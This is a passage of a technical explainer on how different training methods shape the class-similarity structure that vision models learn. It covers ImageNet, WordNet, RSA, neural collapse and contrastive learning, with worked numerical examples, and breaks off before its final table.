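# How supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised training change the class relations vision models learn

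## What does it mean for a vision model to relate its classes?

In computer vision, a class is a kind of thing that a model can recognise in a picture, such as a husky or a fire engine. A model's class relations are the pattern of which classes it treats as similar and which as different. Trained models generally place a husky close to a wolf and far from a fire engine, and a diagram of all their classes often resembles a family tree, with dogs grouped within mammals and mammals within animals. The photographs alone might be enough to produce this tree, since huskies look like wolves. The labels or captions used in training could also contribute, and some of the tree may come from the way researchers measure similarity.

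Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Its builders took the classes from WordNet, a dictionary of English that arranges nouns in a tree of kinds. Each class keeps its WordNet number. For example, ImageNet's *browse synsets* lists the dogsled as n03218198. Ordinary training on ImageNet gives the model the labels but no information about how the tree connects them.

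### Three kinds of training

A supervised classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, each with one class from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model to give that class the highest score. The label "husky" doesn't indicate that "wolf" would be a smaller mistake than "fire engine".

A self-supervised model learns from images alone, through a task made from those images. A common method is to make two altered copies of a photograph by cropping and recolouring it, then train the model to represent both copies alike. SimCLR and DINO are well-known examples.

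A language-supervised model learns from images paired with captions, mostly from the web. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP processes images and text in separate parts and learns to match each image with its caption. The caption for a photo of a dog can mention the breed, the snow and the sled behind the dog, so it can contain much more information than a class label, but it can also leave out the dog.

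### From pictures to a table of similarities

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the output of the last into a new list of numbers. The list from a layer near the end is the image's embedding. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers, so we can picture it as a point or an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Which layer researchers use depends on the kind of model. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used the space that images and captions share for models like CLIP. For supervised ImageNet classifiers, they tried the last two layers and reported the better result.

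The usual way to compare two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because they differ only in length, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

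Researchers usually measure class relations with a class similarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair of classes rather than each pair of images. There are three common ways to fill it in.

One can compare class centroids. The centroid of "husky" is the average embedding of all the husky pictures in a test set, and the entry for husky and wolf is the cosine similarity of their centroids. This works for any model that produces embeddings, including self-supervised models that have no list of classes.

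A classifier's class relations can also be measured without images. Its final layer holds one list of weights for each class, and a class's score is the product of its weights with the image's embedding, plus, in most networks, a constant. The weights for "husky" therefore act as a template, and the score is higher the more closely an embedding points in their direction. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) take the cosine similarity of each pair of templates and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and CLIP lack such a layer, so the researchers use averaged image features for these models instead. When a classifier is compared with CLIP, the two may therefore differ in how their class relations were measured as well as in how they were trained.

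The confusion matrix gives a more indirect view, through the model's mistakes. It counts how many pictures of each class the model assigned to each other class. If a model labels 8 of 50 huskies as wolves and 2 of 50 wolves as huskies, the confusion rates are 0.16 and 0.04. Filus and colleagues average the two rates to make the table symmetric, which here gives 0.10. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) keeps them separate. For an accurate model, most entries between different classes are zero. The model may never mistake a husky for a sled or a fire engine, and the table then can't show whether it relates huskies more closely to one than to the other.

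### WordNet as a yardstick

A class similarity matrix describes a model, but judging whether its relations make sense requires something to compare it with. WordNet is the most common choice. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes a database that links English words to sets of synonyms. Each set, or synset, stands for one meaning, so that "dog" the animal and "dog" the sausage have separate entries. For nouns the main link is "is a kind of". Filus and colleagues print the chain that leads from the most general noun down to one of the ImageNet classes:

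entity → physical entity → object → whole → living thing → organism → animal → chordate → vertebrate → mammal → placental → carnivore → canine → dog → hunting dog → sporting dog → retriever → golden retriever

Counting "entity" as depth 1, the golden retriever is at depth 18. The chain for a garbage truck has the same first four entries and then continues to "artifact", so the most specific category that contains both classes is "whole". This is their lowest common ancestor, and its depth, 4, is one measure of how closely they are related. The lowest common ancestor of a golden retriever and a wolf is "canine", at depth 13.

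Path similarity is the other common measure. Wn, a Python library for dictionaries of this type, defines it as 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of steps on the shortest route between two entries. The route from dog to cat has four steps, up through "canine" to "carnivore" and down through "feline", so their similarity is 0.2, the value shown in NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*. Filus and Żarski chose this measure because it had tracked human ratings of relatedness better than the alternatives in an earlier comparison.

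The two measures can disagree. WordNet divides dogs very finely, and every extra level adds a step to the path. A Siberian husky is a sled dog, which is a working dog, which is a dog, so it is seven steps from a golden retriever but only five from a wolf. The husky is therefore closer to the wolf by path similarity (0.167 against 0.125), but closer to the retriever by the depth of the common ancestor, because the ancestor it shares with the retriever, "dog", is one level below the one it shares with the wolf, "canine".

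### Human judgement as a yardstick

The alternative is to ask people. The largest body of answers concerns *THINGS*, a collection of objects and photographs that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) assembled for research in psychology and neuroscience. They began with about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness, kept the concrete nouns, and removed synonyms and things that can't be photographed, such as dragons. Then they showed online workers a picture of each remaining object and dropped those that people did not reliably call by the expected name. This left 1,854 objects, and the collection has 26,107 photographs of them. They also matched each word with WordNet to settle its meaning. The naming test favours everyday words over specialist ones, because many people who see a blue jay will just say "bird". ImageNet, by contrast, has over a hundred breeds of dog.

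To measure similarity, researchers show a person three of the objects and ask which is the odd one out. If someone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra picks the candelabra, that counts as one judgment that the cat and dog are similar. People don't have to rate similarity with a number, which different people would do on different scales. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, gathered 4.70 million such choices from 12,340 participants. These cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. To fill the gaps, they fitted a statistical model that gives each object a position on 66 dimensions, such as how colourful or animal-like it is, and predicts choices from those positions.

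A vision model can do the same task. Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each pair of the three picture embeddings and take the picture outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. Guessing would match the human answer a third of the time. Because people disagree over triplets such as knife, table and candelabra, the upper limit is only about 67 percent, as estimated from repeated trials with different people. Any model's score should be compared with that limit.

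### Comparing two tables

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the standard way to compare a model with a yardstick. It came out of neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain scans with computer models even though the two have no units in common. RSA describes each system by the table of distances between its responses to the same items, and then compares the tables (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). One table can therefore come from lists of 2,048 numbers and the other from a dictionary. Each table is symmetric and its diagonal only compares classes with themselves, so the comparison uses the cells on one side of the diagonal, which for 1,000 classes is 499,500 numbers per table. Many studies, including that of Muttenthaler and colleagues, use Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the numbers.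 It is 1 if both tables rank the pairs identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Filus and Żarski instead take the cosine between two whole tables, so their scores are not on the same scale as RSA correlations.

Four classes are enough to see how it works. Here is an invented class similarity matrix for a model:

| | Husky | Wolf | Sled | Fire engine |
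|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Wolf | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sled | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Fire engine | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |

Four classes make six pairs. The next table sets the model's numbers beside the path similarities that come from counting steps in WordNet.

| Pair | Model | Steps in WordNet | Path similarity | Rank in model | Rank in WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
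| Husky, wolf | 0.80 | 5 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 |
| Husky, sled | 0.55 | 13 | 0.071 | 2 | 3 |
| Sled, fire engine | 0.40 | 6 | 0.143 | 3 | 2 |
| Wolf, sled | 0.30 | 15 | 0.063 | 4 | 4 |
| Husky, fire engine | 0.15 | 16 | 0.059 | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf, fire engine | 0.10 | 18 | 0.053 | 6 | 6 |

The rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs, and Spearman's correlation is 0.94. (Pearson's correlation, which uses the numbers themselves, is 0.77.) In the WordNet column, the husky is two steps closer to the sled than the wolf is. This is because WordNet is not quite a tree. "Dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal", and the second gives it a shorter path to "animal" that the wolf lacks. The difference has nothing to do with huskies pulling sleds.

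A dendrogram draws a similarity matrix as a tree. Hierarchical clustering builds the tree by joining the two most similar classes into a group, then repeatedly joining the next most similar classes or groups until all of them are connected. The height of each join shows how similar the joined parts were. In the example, husky and wolf join first, at 0.80. The next join depends on how we define the similarity between a class and a group. If we use the average over the group's members, the sled's similarity to the husky and wolf is (0.55 + 0.30)/2 = 0.425, slightly more than its 0.40 with the fire engine, so the sled joins the animals. If we use the lowest value among the members, the figure drops to 0.30, so the sled joins the fire engine and the tree separates animals from vehicles. The same six similarities can therefore produce different trees, and the procedure would produce a tree even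 from random numbers.

### Three ways for classes to be close

The invented model puts the husky unusually close to the sled. They often appear in the same photograph, though they don't look alike and one is an animal and the other a vehicle. Psychologists call this a thematic relation, which holds between things that play parts in the same scene or event, like a dog and a leash. A taxonomic relation holds between things of the same kind, such as a wolf and a husky, or a sled and a fire engine, which are both vehicles. A visual relation holds between things that look alike.

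All three turn up in real networks. Filus and colleagues found that EfficientNet, a supervised classifier, closely relates coral reefs to two classes that WordNet places far away from them. One was the bolete, a mushroom, which they attributed to appearance because boletes and corals both grow in clumps. The other was the rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs and so gets photographed there. These explanations rest on inspecting a few pictures rather than on a controlled test, but neither relation can be taxonomic in any useful sense, because each pair's lowest common ancestor in WordNet is "object", at depth 3.

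People can tell the relations apart when asked to. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave different groups an odd-one-out task with the same 190 THINGS objects, to be judged by appearance, by concept, or by where the objects would be found. A chick goes with a parrot when people judge by concept and with a tractor when they judge by place, since a farm may have both chicks and tractors. The "concept" instruction asked about use and function, so it is broader than WordNet's "is a kind of". The original THINGS task specified no criterion, and its answers mix all three kinds of judgment.

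These relations tend to go together, which makes it hard to compare models. Wolves and huskies are of one kind and also look alike, so a model that responded only to fur and outline would match WordNet on that pair. It might well match WordNet on the sled and the fire engine too, because both are hard and straight-edged, and so score highly without grouping anything by kind. Or suppose that people rank the six pairs by how often the things occur together, from most to least: husky and sled, husky and wolf, wolf and sled, sled and fire engine, husky and fire engine, wolf and fire engine. The invented model's correlation with that ranking is 0.89, almost as high as its 0.94 with WordNet, so we can't tell from either figure which relation the model learned in training.

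One remedy is to look at pairs on which the relations disagree, like the bolete and the reef. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) takes a similar approach, using images that CLIP and DINO score very differently, and reports that CLIP groups them more by kind of object and DINO more by appearance. Another remedy is partial correlation, which tests how well one measure fits after removing what the others explain. Kim and colleagues applied it to recordings of brain activity from people looking at the 190 objects. Judgements of appearance and of concept each explained something that the other judgements did not, but judgements about where things belong added almost nothing to those two.

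## Why does a classifier trained on separate labels relate its classes at all?

The 1,000 standard ImageNet classes are all end points of the WordNet tree, so, as Filus and Żarski point out, the labels have no built-in hierarchy. There is no "dog" or "animal" label to connect one breed with another. The usual training method doesn't supply these connections either, yet classifiers trained this way still relate their classes.

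### The loss ignores which wrong class a model favours

For each picture, the final layer computes a score z for every class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_i y_i log q_i

Here y is the label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class (a "one-hot" label). The zeros cancel every term but one, so the loss is −log of the probability the model gave the correct class. If a model gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 for a photo of a husky, the loss is 0.36, whether the remaining 0.3 goes to "wolf" or "fire engine".

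Trained models nevertheless divide that remainder very unequally. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photo of a BMW. A good classifier will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

Even very small probabilities can contain a lot of information about similarity. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits and then trained a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities, which they first flattened so that the tiny ones would count. In one experiment they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. All it could learn about 3s came from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. It still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, once the researchers had raised the constant that sets how readily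 it answers "3". (They chose the size of that correction on the test set, which flatters the result somewhat.)

They also grouped the classes that a Google classifier with 15,000 labels often predicted together. One group contained several kinds of bridge, a viaduct and a chimney, and another contained car models such as the Toyota Corolla and the Opel Astra. A third contained tea parties, Easter, bridal showers and baby showers. The car models are the same kind of thing, the chimney probably joined the bridges because of how it looks, and the parties share a setting. All three kinds of relation therefore appeared in a network trained on separate labels.

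### Similar pictures produce similar templates

The relations come from the way training changes the templates, the final layer's weights for each class. After a picture with embedding h, training changes the template of each class i in proportion to

(y_i − q_i) h

The value of y is 1 for the correct class, so that class's template moves towards the embedding. The other templates move away from it, and each moves further the higher the probability the model gave its class.

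Take an invented network with three classes, whose embedding has three numbers that measure fur, a face mask and wheels. The templates start at zero, so the model gives each class a probability of 1/3. One training step on a photo of each class then has this effect:

| Class | Embedding of its photo (fur, mask, wheels) | Template after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0.67, −1) |
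| Wolf | (3, 0, 0) | (1, −0.33, −1) |
| Fire engine | (0, 0, 3) | (−2, −0.33, 2) |

The husky and wolf templates now have a cosine similarity of 0.78, and each has a similarity close to −0.95 with the fire engine template. This difference exists because the husky and wolf photos both show fur, not because of anything in the labels.

Later in training, cross-entropy's same rule reduces the similarity it first created between related classes. Suppose the model now gives a husky photo 0.55 for husky, 0.44 for wolf and 0.01 for fire engine. The next step subtracts 0.44h from the wolf's template but only 0.01h from the fire engine's, so the wrong class most like husky gets the largest correction. Wolf photos add the fur back to the wolf's template, and over many steps the husky and wolf templates come to differ mainly in the face mask.

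In a real network, the layers below the templates learn at the same time. All the classes share these layers, and a detector for fur or wheels is useful for many of them.

### Broad groups separate first

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied the mistakes that publicly available convolutional ImageNet classifiers made on the dataset's 50,000 validation pictures. They reordered the rows and columns of the confusion matrices to put similar classes side by side. Two large blocks appeared along the diagonal, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artifacts such as vehicles and devices. The two blocks contained more than 98 percent of all mistakes. If mistakes fell at random and the blocks were of equal size, only about half would stay within a block.

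Most of the mistakes in each block fell within smaller blocks inside it. Sorting the matrix by similarity was bound to produce some clustering, but the researchers found the same grouping when they arranged the classes in WordNet's order. None of the classifiers had used the WordNet tree in training.

They then trained AlexNet and examined its confusion matrix after each epoch, or pass through the training pictures. The two main blocks were visible after the first epoch and subgroups emerged in the second. By the end of training, most of the remaining mistakes were within narrow groups. To find where in the network the groups separate, the team trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. Classifiers on early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the one on the final layer, but separating narrow groups required features from deeper layers.

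Many of the features that set a group apart came from shape, pose or background. For example, background helped distinguish fishes and geological formations, and some neurons responded to both wheeled vehicles and mammals because they detected a similar pose. A group of classes that looks taxonomic in the confusion matrix may therefore be based on features that have little to do with taxonomy.

One of their tests shows this more directly because it changed only the pictures and not the network. They ran GoogLeNet, another classifier, on greyscale versions of the validation pictures. Its precision (the share of its answers within a group that belonged there) fell by 60 percent for fruits and 67 percent for dishes, but by only 3 percent for wheeled vehicles. It now mistook food mainly for things in other groups, such as tableware, cookware, fungi and fishes, so colour had helped to keep the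 food classes together.

The size of the groups can't explain why networks learn broad categories before individual classes. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained ordinary 1,000-class networks and scored each answer by whether it fell in the right WordNet superclass, a broader category containing several classes. A random guess is far more likely to land in the right half of ImageNet than on the right breed of dog, so they also scored the same answers on superclasses of the same sizes filled with random classes. The networks came close to their best accuracy on the WordNet superclasses early in training. On the random ones, after a correction for lucky guesses, they improved only as fast as on the individual classes.

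### Why gradient descent learns broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties. The network has two layers of weights and is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. Here is a slightly enlarged version of their example:

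| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into separate patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it. One pattern here contrasts the two animals with the two plants and links that contrast to moving and having roots. Each pattern has a singular value s, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

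Saxe and colleagues showed that a network starting from very small weights learns these patterns independently of one another. If a is the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far, it changes over time according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is what remains to be learned. The factor a is there because the two layers multiply each other, so that a weak pattern in one layer slows down learning in the other. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a long period of almost no change followed by a rapid rise. The time that a pattern needs to grow from a tiny strength ε to nearly its full strength is

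t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, the example works out as follows:

| Pattern | Singular value | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9τ |

The network learns the broad distinction before the narrow ones because more items take part in it, which gives it a larger singular value. The gap in learning time grows with the size of the groups. With a hundred animals and a hundred plants, the singular value for animals against plants would be about 10 and the network would learn it in 0.9τ, while the distinctions between single animals would still take 6.9τ. The gap also depends on depth, because with a single layer of weights the factor a disappears from the equation and the network learns all the patterns at almost the same time.

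This theory doesn't apply directly to image classifiers. The theory's network receives the canary and the salmon as unrelated signals, and the relations are in the properties it must predict. In a classifier, the labels are unrelated and the pictures resemble one another. If both the inputs and the labels were unrelated, every singular value would be the same and no distinction would be learned before the others. With pictures as inputs, each row of the table becomes the average picture of one class, and the strongest patterns are those on which many of these averages differ together. The exact solution no longer holds, because it assumes uncorrelated inputs, but it still suggests that the pictures play the role that the properties play in the model, which fits the greyscale result.

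### Neural collapse

If training continued for long enough, the relations might disappear. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly. The probabilities are still below 1, so the loss is above zero and the weights keep changing. Papyan and colleagues found that the embeddings of each class move towards their class centroid, and that the centroids become equally far from one another. The templates end up pointing in the same directions as the centroids. They called this neural collapse.

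It is easy to work out the angle between the centroids. Subtract the overall average from each of the C centroids, so that they add up to zero, and scale them to length 1. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Since the sum is zero,

c = −1/(C − 1)

For three classes this is −0.5, so the similarity between the husky and the wolf in the invented network would fall from 0.78 to −0.5, the same as between the husky and the fire engine. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001. Every off-diagonal cell in a class similarity matrix would then hold the same number. Its correlation with WordNet would be undefined, with no ranking to compare, and a dendrogram would join all the classes at a single height.

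Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and the centroids moved towards this arrangement throughout. If networks normally reached it, the hierarchy in supervised classifiers would only be a temporary stage of training. There are several reasons to think that ordinary ImageNet models stop well short of that arrangement.

Papyan and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs, leaving the pictures uncropped and in their original colours, which makes them easier to memorise. The additional training improved accuracy on new pictures for most of the smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it raised one network's accuracy from 47.3 to 50.1 percent but lowered that of the other two, from 65.4 to 64.5 percent and from 65.0 to 62.4 percent. There may therefore be little reason to train an ImageNet classifier for so long if the goal is accuracy.

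*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists three conditions that full collapse also requires: the number of classes is at most the number of dimensions plus one, every class has the same number of examples, and nearly identical embeddings belong to the same class. ResNet-50 meets the first condition on ImageNet, with 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes. But ImageNet doesn't fully meet the third, since some of its classes are near duplicates.

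Papyan and colleagues computed their centroids from training pictures, whereas researchers who compare class relations generally use test pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed on the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but not on the test pictures. An earlier paper by Galanti and colleagues found that collapse does carry over to new pictures, so the evidence is divided.

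### What survives collapse

Some structure can remain even on the training pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and training a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The usual measurements showed that its representations had collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

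They could even recover the ten original classes from the network. They split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on the result. It reached over 93 percent accuracy on the ten classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

This experiment concerns differences within a label, but class relations hold between labels, which a second experiment tests more directly. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, so a network had to treat half of the cats as one class and the other half as another. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten clusters rather than twenty. By the end, the network had separated the twenty labels, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the rest. So a relation that comes from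 the images can persist even when the labels contradict it, at least when the two classes look exactly alike. In the experiments with merged labels, though, the effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the training settings.

In both experiments, the structure of the pictures appeared early and the structure of the labels later. Malashin and colleagues saw a similar order on ImageNet, where the superclasses showed signs of collapse before the 1,000 classes did. Late training then removed relations between classes from the embeddings.

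### Class relations over the course of training

Filus and Żarski followed the whole process in six networks, which they trained from scratch for 400 epochs on mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Three were convolutional networks, two were vision transformers (a newer design that divides a picture into patches) and one combined both designs. At each stage they compared the templates with one another and with WordNet, and they divided the process into three phases.

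In the first phase, similar classes quickly move together and dissimilar ones move apart. The similarity of each class to its closest neighbours peaked around epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and around epoch 40 in the transformers. The match with WordNet rose steeply over roughly the first 25 epochs, while most of the improvement in accuracy took 50 to 100 epochs.

During the next phase, refinement, close neighbours move apart again. The similarities of both the closest and the most distant pairs drift towards zero. This is near the value that collapse would produce, −1/(C − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 classes. The match with WordNet declines only slightly, and the relations hardly change in the last phase, so most of the hierarchy is still present at epoch 400.

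We would expect this sequence from the template rule, which first draws similar classes together and then pushes hardest against the closest ones. Filus and Żarski offer this as one explanation for the decline. They also suggest that the networks may be learning relations that WordNet's path similarity doesn't capture, such as part-whole relations. The match with WordNet would then fall even if the learned relations became richer. Their measurements don't show which explanation matters more.

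Class groupings appeared later in the networks' mistakes than in their templates. After five epochs, the templates of a ResNet-18 already showed separate blocks for animals and artifacts, but its confusion matrix did not show them clearly until about epoch 25. At epoch 5, another network, MobileNetV2, still mistook a missile for a dalmatian, although it also made more sensible mistakes, such as confusing a golden retriever with another breed. By epoch 50 it was mostly confusing similar things, such as parallel bars and a horizontal bar. The mistakes left at epoch 299 often involved unusual pictures, such as a dog hidden in a plastic box, or doubtful labels. As a result, the mistakes became slightly less related to the correct answer late in training. A very accurate model's confusion matrix may reflect odd photographs as much as how the model relates its classes.

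### What the choice of labels adds

Although the labels contain no relations, the list of classes determines which differences a network has to learn. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but used only the dataset's 20 official superclasses as labels. Bicycles and motorcycles became mixed up in the embeddings but stayed apart from buses and trains, although all four had the same label. Crabs and lobsters also merged. When the researchers formed the superclasses at random instead, the classes within each one stayed much more distinct, presumably because they looked less alike.

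To tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart, a network must learn to distinguish muzzles, ears and coats, which it wouldn't need to do if there were a single "dog" class. Alsallakh and colleagues found that AlexNet separated dogs from everything else but often confused one breed with another. A hundred breeds form 4,950 pairs, about 1 percent of all the pairs in ImageNet, yet they account for a noticeable share of its mistakes. The breeds may also make dogs as a group stand out more. In the model of Saxe and colleagues, a distinction that involves more items is stronger and is learned faster. If classifiers behave the same way, a label list with a hundred kinds of chair and a single dog class would produce a different hierarchy, even though the objects in the world were the same.

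Labels can also supply the relations directly. Alsallakh and colleagues added branches to AlexNet that had to predict each picture's broad group during training, starting with three groups at the first layer. The share of pictures whose correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6 to 13.0 percent. This suggests that ordinary labels had left out useful information, although Malashin and colleagues caution that some of the reported gains from such methods come from comparisons with poorly trained networks. Mehta and Bonner (2026) found in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* that training on broad labels alone, with as few as eight classes, can bring the relations closer to human judgements.

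Some pairs of classes are close because of faults in ImageNet's class list. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that these faults affect about 5 percent of the 1,000 classes. The list includes both "sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses", and both "missile" and "projectile, missile". It also has separate classes for "bolete" and "mushroom", although a bolete is a mushroom, and for "wing" and "airplane". A network can hardly avoid relating such classes, since the same photograph could belong to either. WordNet sometimes places them on different branches, so a model that correctly treats two names for the same thing as similar will score worse when compared with WordNet.

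## Do models trained on images alone group classes in the same way?

A self-supervised model is trained without class labels, so if its class relations still form a tree, labels aren't necessary to produce one. ImageNet's classes may still influence the model indirectly, because people chose the photographs class by class, as Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) point out in *Divide and Contrast*.

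### Every image as its own class

In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that a supervised classifier shown a leopard scores "jaguar" well above "bookcase". They argued that this happens because leopards and jaguars look alike in the images, not because of the annotations. If so, a network should still learn the similarity from labels that contain no information about what kind of object each image shows. They therefore treated each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images as its own class and trained a network to tell them all apart.

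A final layer with 1.2 million templates would be impractical, and a template for one image is of no use for new ones. Wu and colleagues instead compared each image's embedding with the stored embeddings of the other images. Dropping the templates raised nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.0 to 80.8 percent. On ImageNet, the method reached 46.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

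However, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model places related classes near each other. It shows that images of leopards lie near other images of leopards, but they could still be no nearer to images of jaguars than to images of bookcases.

### The contrastive loss

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is a simpler version of the same idea. It takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

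ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here z_i is the network's output for copy i, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the other copies in place of the templates. The network has to pick out the partner from all the other copies in the batch. Splitting the logarithm shows the two parts of the loss:

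ℓ(i, j) = −sim(z_i, z_j)/τ + log Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ)

The first part pulls partners together. On its own, it would let the network give every picture the same output, a failure called representation collapse. The second part prevents this by pushing each copy away from the others, and it pushes hardest against the closest ones. With τ = 0.1, the push against a copy at a similarity of 0.8 is about 20 times as strong as against one at 0.5. A wolf in the same batch as a husky therefore gets a stronger push than a fire engine, as in the later stages of supervised training.

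The output z comes from the projection head, a small extra network that Chen and colleagues discard after training. Researchers normally take the embedding from the layer before this head, so a theory about z applies only indirectly to the usual measurements.

### Similar images are those whose copies could be confused

Since the loss pushes every photograph away from every other, we might expect perfect training to space them all equally, like the classes in neural collapse. But some copies are ambiguous. If a copy shows only grey fur, its partner could be another piece of a husky or another piece of a wolf, and the network does best by giving both a high score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a candidate b is the partner of a are proportional to

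p₊(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))

The numerator is the probability that one photograph yields both altered copies, and the denominator is the probability of drawing the two copies independently. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) shows that SimCLR's loss is lowest when exp(sim/τ) is proportional to this ratio. At that optimum, two images are similar to the degree that someone could confuse their altered copies, though a real network may not be able to reach it exactly.

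### How chains of images join a class and a superclass

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) represents these probabilities as a network called the augmentation graph. Its points are all the altered copies that photographs could yield. The weight of the link between two copies is the probability that one photograph yields both. The link between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight of almost zero.

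Two very different photos of French bulldogs may have no link either, but a chain of other bulldog photos, each overlapping with the next, can connect them. Imagine a random walk along the links between three views of a bulldog: front, three-quarter and side. At each step from the front view, the walk stays put with probability 0.8 and moves to the three-quarter view with probability 0.2. From the three-quarter view, it moves to each of the other two with probability 0.2. The front and side views have no direct link, so a walk that starts at the front can't reach the side in one step. It has a 4 percent chance of being there after two steps, and after many steps it is equally likely to be at any of the three views.

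The same process can join classes into a superclass. In an invented world of huskies, wolves, fire engines and garbage trucks, all equally common, each copy is sorted by the class it most resembles. A step from a husky copy leads to another husky copy 90 percent of the time, to a wolf copy 8 percent, and to each kind of vehicle 1 percent, and the other classes follow the same pattern. After ten steps, a walk that began at a husky is at a husky 48 percent of the time, at a wolf 35 percent, and at either kind of vehicle 17 percent. Someone who knew only the walk's position could then infer little about which animal it started from, but still a good deal about whether it started from an animal.

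In this world, the contrast between animals and vehicles shrinks by a factor of 0.96 with each step, and the contrast between husky and wolf by 0.82. These factors are eigenvalues of the graph's matrix of links. HaoChen and colleagues propose a variant of the contrastive loss,

L(f) = −2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²]

where x⁺ is the partner of x and x⁻ is a random copy. They prove that minimising it makes the network learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, as many as the embedding has dimensions. Broad distinctions therefore take priority over narrow ones, much as they do in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

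The following cosine similarities would be optimal in the invented world:

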